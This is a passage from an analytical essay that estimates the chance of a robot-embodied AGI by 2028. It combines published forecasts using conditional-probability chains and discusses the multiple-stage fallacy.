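| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The other three tests are also harder, so the gap can't be read simply as the extra time forecasters think robots need. A two-hour Turing test with hostile judges is much harder than an ordinary one, and AI companies have little reason to build a system that hides that it is an AI. If the APPS benchmark contains enough faulty problems, even a perfect programmer might not reach 90%. The two groups of forecasters also overlap only partly. To isolate the effect of robotics, Metaculus would have to ask the harder question again without the model-car test.

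The assembly test is also much easier in most respects than what the 2028 forecast requires. One success is enough, the arms can be bolted to a bench, and the computer can be anywhere. The question can also resolve without a demonstration if the developers confidently and credibly state that their system meets the criteria. The test may be harder in one respect, because a model car has many tiny parts, and a robot could meet the 80/80 standard for household tasks without being able to fit them. People could also dispute whether Astra directing somebody else's robot policy would count, since the criteria exclude a system cobbled together from specialised parts.

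Even so, this is the closest thing to a published forecast of mental and physical ability in one system. Forecasters put a 25% probability on a date before 26 March 2028, so they give slightly less than 25% by the strict deadline of 1 January 2028. Drawing a straight line from that quartile to the median gives roughly 32% by the end of 2028. The Manifold market had an expected date of 2036, but few people had traded on it, and the date is an average that a few very late guesses can push back.

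### Forecasts of computer work

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives some of the earliest dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and acknowledged that nobody knows which METR time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

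Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their dates far more in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both milestones cover only digital work.

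The group used several methods, one of which extends the recent growth in AI's judgement about which research to pursue and gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028. The results agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, because they all extend the same recent burst of progress and will all be wrong if it proves temporary. The group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, so the group's members had good reason to change their minds and some reason to trust their models less.

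Lifland and colleagues published their forecasts quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. That is a substantial assumption, given that OpenAI shelved a model over safety concerns in the past year. If white-collar automation before 2028 has a 50% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, the overall probability is 40%.

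Others who follow the same evidence are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. Naam objects that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles real tasks of only about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for badly specified tasks and faulty tools. Estimates of task length based on the Epoch index and METR's chart are 33 to 41 times longer. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, progress depends more on budgets than the AI Futures Project assumes.

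The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI much later, with a median expert date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century at all. Its definition also covers only non-physical work. According to Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an AI must outperform a top-10% professional at 90% of that work, for no more than five times what the person costs.

The panel's date is more than 20 years later than the AI Futures Project's mainly because the two groups disagree about how fast AI will progress. Definitions don't explain the gap, since the project requires AI that is better than the top experts at virtually all digital tasks, which is at least as demanding as the panel's definition. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's Anthropic study. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that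 superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. The panel's forecast may therefore be out of date, though it is hard to say by how much.

Some forecasts don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its October 2026 predictions with just "AGI 2027". It graded its ten predictions from the year before as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Lee notes that the report counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if every condition holds. The same rule should apply to the 2028 forecast.

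### Forecasts that include physical work

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 2,778 researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. But when asked about full automation of every occupation, they put the 50% point at 2116. A machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question had a very large effect. The researchers answered long before GPT-6 Astra or π0.7 existed.

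In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will reach a much harder milestone, the ability to run its own mines, factories and power plants, and keep growing, if everyone died. Cotra thinks AI will probably reach this milestone within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years.

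Their main disagreement also matters for a single robot. Cotra suspects that poor "brains" are the main reason humanoids are not very useful yet, in which case a better model would help right away. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, particularly the hands, and worries about machines that need repair after a few days' use.

Lee's doubts about robot hands count against the 2028 forecast, but much of the delay he predicts doesn't. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots, and the forecast requires only one working design.

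### Multiplying the conditions

To get from separate forecasts to the combined one, we can use the chain rule of probability. Let G mean that an AGI exists by the deadline. Let B mean that it can control a body dependably in unfamiliar places, which combines the second and third conditions. Let C mean that all the computation fits on a lightweight robot. Then:

P(G and B and C) = P(G) × P(B | G) × P(C | G and B)

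The vertical bar means "given", so P(B | G) is the probability of dependable control if an AGI exists. This may be higher than the probability of dependable control in general. The rule holds whether or not the conditions are independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions.

The inputs below are invented to show how the calculation behaves. They are not estimates.

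| Illustration | Generality | Dependable control, given generality | Onboard computation, given both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Sceptical | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

Someone who is 90% sure of AGI and thinks each of the other conditions is more likely than not still ends up below 40% overall. The optimist's overall estimate is 63 times the sceptic's. Their estimates for AGI itself differ by only a factor of three, so most of the difference comes from the conditions about the robot.

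Control has the largest effect because the optimist and the sceptic differ most on it. If the other figures stay at their middle-row values, the product is 2.4% with the sceptic's control figure of 0.1 and 14.4% with the optimist's 0.6. Changing only generality gives a range of 3.6% to 10.8%, and changing only onboard computation gives 3.6% to 12.6%. A good test of robots in unfamiliar homes would therefore reduce the uncertainty in this forecast more than another argument about when AGI will arrive.

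If we use the AI Futures Project's range of 35 to 65% for generality and keep the other middle figures unchanged, the product runs from 4.2% to 7.8%. The group's members disagree greatly about AI, but with those figures for the robot, their disagreement would change the final answer by less than four percentage points.

The conditional probabilities also depend on when AGI arrives. If it arrived in January 2027, developers would have almost a year to connect it to a robot and shrink it before the strict deadline, compared with a few weeks if it arrived in December 2027. The probability of control "given AGI" averages over the possible arrival dates, so it should be lower if most of the probability of AGI falls near the deadline.

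### How the strict and loose versions change the calculation

The loose version allows remote servers, so the onboard factor becomes close to 1. Dropping it raises the products to 54%, 18% and 3%. The sceptic's answer has the largest proportional increase, becoming five times as high. The loose version's later deadline and lower standard of dependability should also raise the control factor.

The strict version's definition of AGI already includes physical tasks, so a forecaster can mistakenly count the difficulty of controlling a body twice. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of an AGI that can do computer work, and a 30% chance that such an AGI can also control a body well enough to do physical jobs. The probability of AGI in the strict sense is then 18%, which should not be multiplied by 0.3 again for control of a body. Only requirements that the 30% left out, such as dependability over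 months of use, should lower it further.

This mistake is easy to make with published numbers. The Metaculus date for the first general system already includes some robotics, so anyone using it for the first factor should use a higher control factor than they would with the AI Futures Project's forecast. It is hard to say how much higher, because assembling one model car doesn't show that a robot can clean a kitchen.

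There is no obvious source of good conditional probabilities. Specialised AI forecasting systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the post thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on these questions, but expected them to improve gradually.

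### Ten steps to less than 1%

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who argued in 2023 that transformative AGI by 2043 was less than 1% likely. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at no more than the cost of human labor, on a scale large enough to transform the economy. They divided the path to it into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

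"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a 60% chance to the invention and mass production of cheap, capable robots. Its lowest estimate is 16%, for cutting the cost of running an AGI below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work. Other steps cover algorithms, chip production, and avoiding derailment by wars, regulation, pandemics or depressions. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Raising the robot estimate to 100% would increase that result to only 0.7%.

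The 2028 forecast is not necessarily less likely than 0.4%, despite allowing 15 fewer years, because one robot with an AGI inside it, however expensive, could satisfy the forecast without transforming the economy. The method still applies, unlike the 0.4% figure, and critics have attacked the method more than any single number.

Their main objection is that a long enough chain of conditions will make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten steps at 80% give 11%. Few people are willing to assign 98% to an uncertain event, so the more steps an analyst lists, the lower the answer tends to be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, in August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and got about 2%. Trump won the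 nomination the next year.

Splitting a step into parts shouldn't change its overall probability. Suppose the chance of dependable control is 30%, and someone divides it into handling objects, finding the way around a home and recovering from errors. The three conditional probabilities must average about 67% for their product to stay at 30%. A cautious analyst who gave each one 50% would get 12.5%, without having learned anything new about robots. The 2028 forecast multiplies only three factors, so it is less vulnerable to this problem than a chain of ten, but anyone who split a factor further would have to give each part a higher probability than the original factor had.

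Chains of conditions also tend to leave out alternative routes. An AGI too large for one Jetson Thor might run on five of them, so it could run onboard without being made smaller. A capable AI might also manage with worse hardware. Critics of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that a very capable AI could do the necessary work with existing robot bodies, while a weaker one would need much better machines. The probability of the robot step would then depend heavily on how capable the AI was.

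There is a reasonable answer to this, at least for AI at about a human level. Plenty of people would control robots remotely for low wages, and they already have general intelligence. If existing robot bodies were good enough for most physical jobs, teleoperated robots should be common. They are rare, which is fairly good evidence that their bodies limit what robots can do. But teleoperators work with the crude equipment that Holson criticised, and an AI with direct access to every sensor and motor might be able to do more with the same robot.

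### When one success makes the others more likely

Silver's example also shows that success at one stage can change the odds at the next. A candidate who survives the first two stages is probably stronger than he seemed, so his chance at the third should go up. Similarly, if AGI exists by 2028, AI research probably went unusually fast, and robots would probably be better too.

Second Thoughts, a publication about AI, considers the claim that once AI can do most knowledge work, highly capable robots will follow within a few years. The writer gives reasons for optimism, including AI-assisted research and heavy investment, but concedes that this is "handwaving". Even if the claim is correct, a wait of a few years would miss 2028 unless AI can do most knowledge work very soon.

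A small calculation shows how much the connection matters. Suppose there is a 60% chance of AGI by the deadline, and that dependable control has a 30% chance with AGI but only a 5% chance without it. The overall chance of dependable control is:

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20

The probability of both happening is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. Multiplying the two overall probabilities, 0.6 and 0.2, gives 12%, which is a third too low because it treats the conditions as independent.

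Uncertainty about the general pace of progress can have an even larger effect. Suppose someone thinks the optimistic and sceptical rows of the earlier table are equally likely to be right. Averaging each column before multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.45, or about 9%. That person's forecast should instead be the average of the two rows' overall probabilities, 38% and 0.6%, which is about 19%. The first method gives too low a figure because it ignores that each success is evidence for the optimistic row. That evidence raises the second and third probabilities from 35% and 45% to about 48% and 67%.

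These corrections favour the optimists, but they have a limit. A combination of events can never be more likely than its least likely part:

P(G and B and C) ≤ the smallest of P(G), P(B) and P(C)

These are overall probabilities, not the conditional ones in the table. In the example with AGI and control, the combined chance could not exceed 20%, however closely the two were connected, because dependable control had only a 20% chance.

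This check doesn't depend on how many steps an analyst lists, so the multiple-stage fallacy can't affect it. An analyst might give a 5% chance that some light robot, controlled by any kind of software, will handle 80% of ordinary tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places by the end of 2028. That analyst can then give the loose version no more than 5%, even if they are certain that an AGI will exist by then. Yao Maoqing's earliest date for robots of roughly that standard is September 2029. If his timeline is otherwise right, a sudden leap in AI's ability to do computer work would make the forecast come true only if it also made the robots arrive sooner than he expects.
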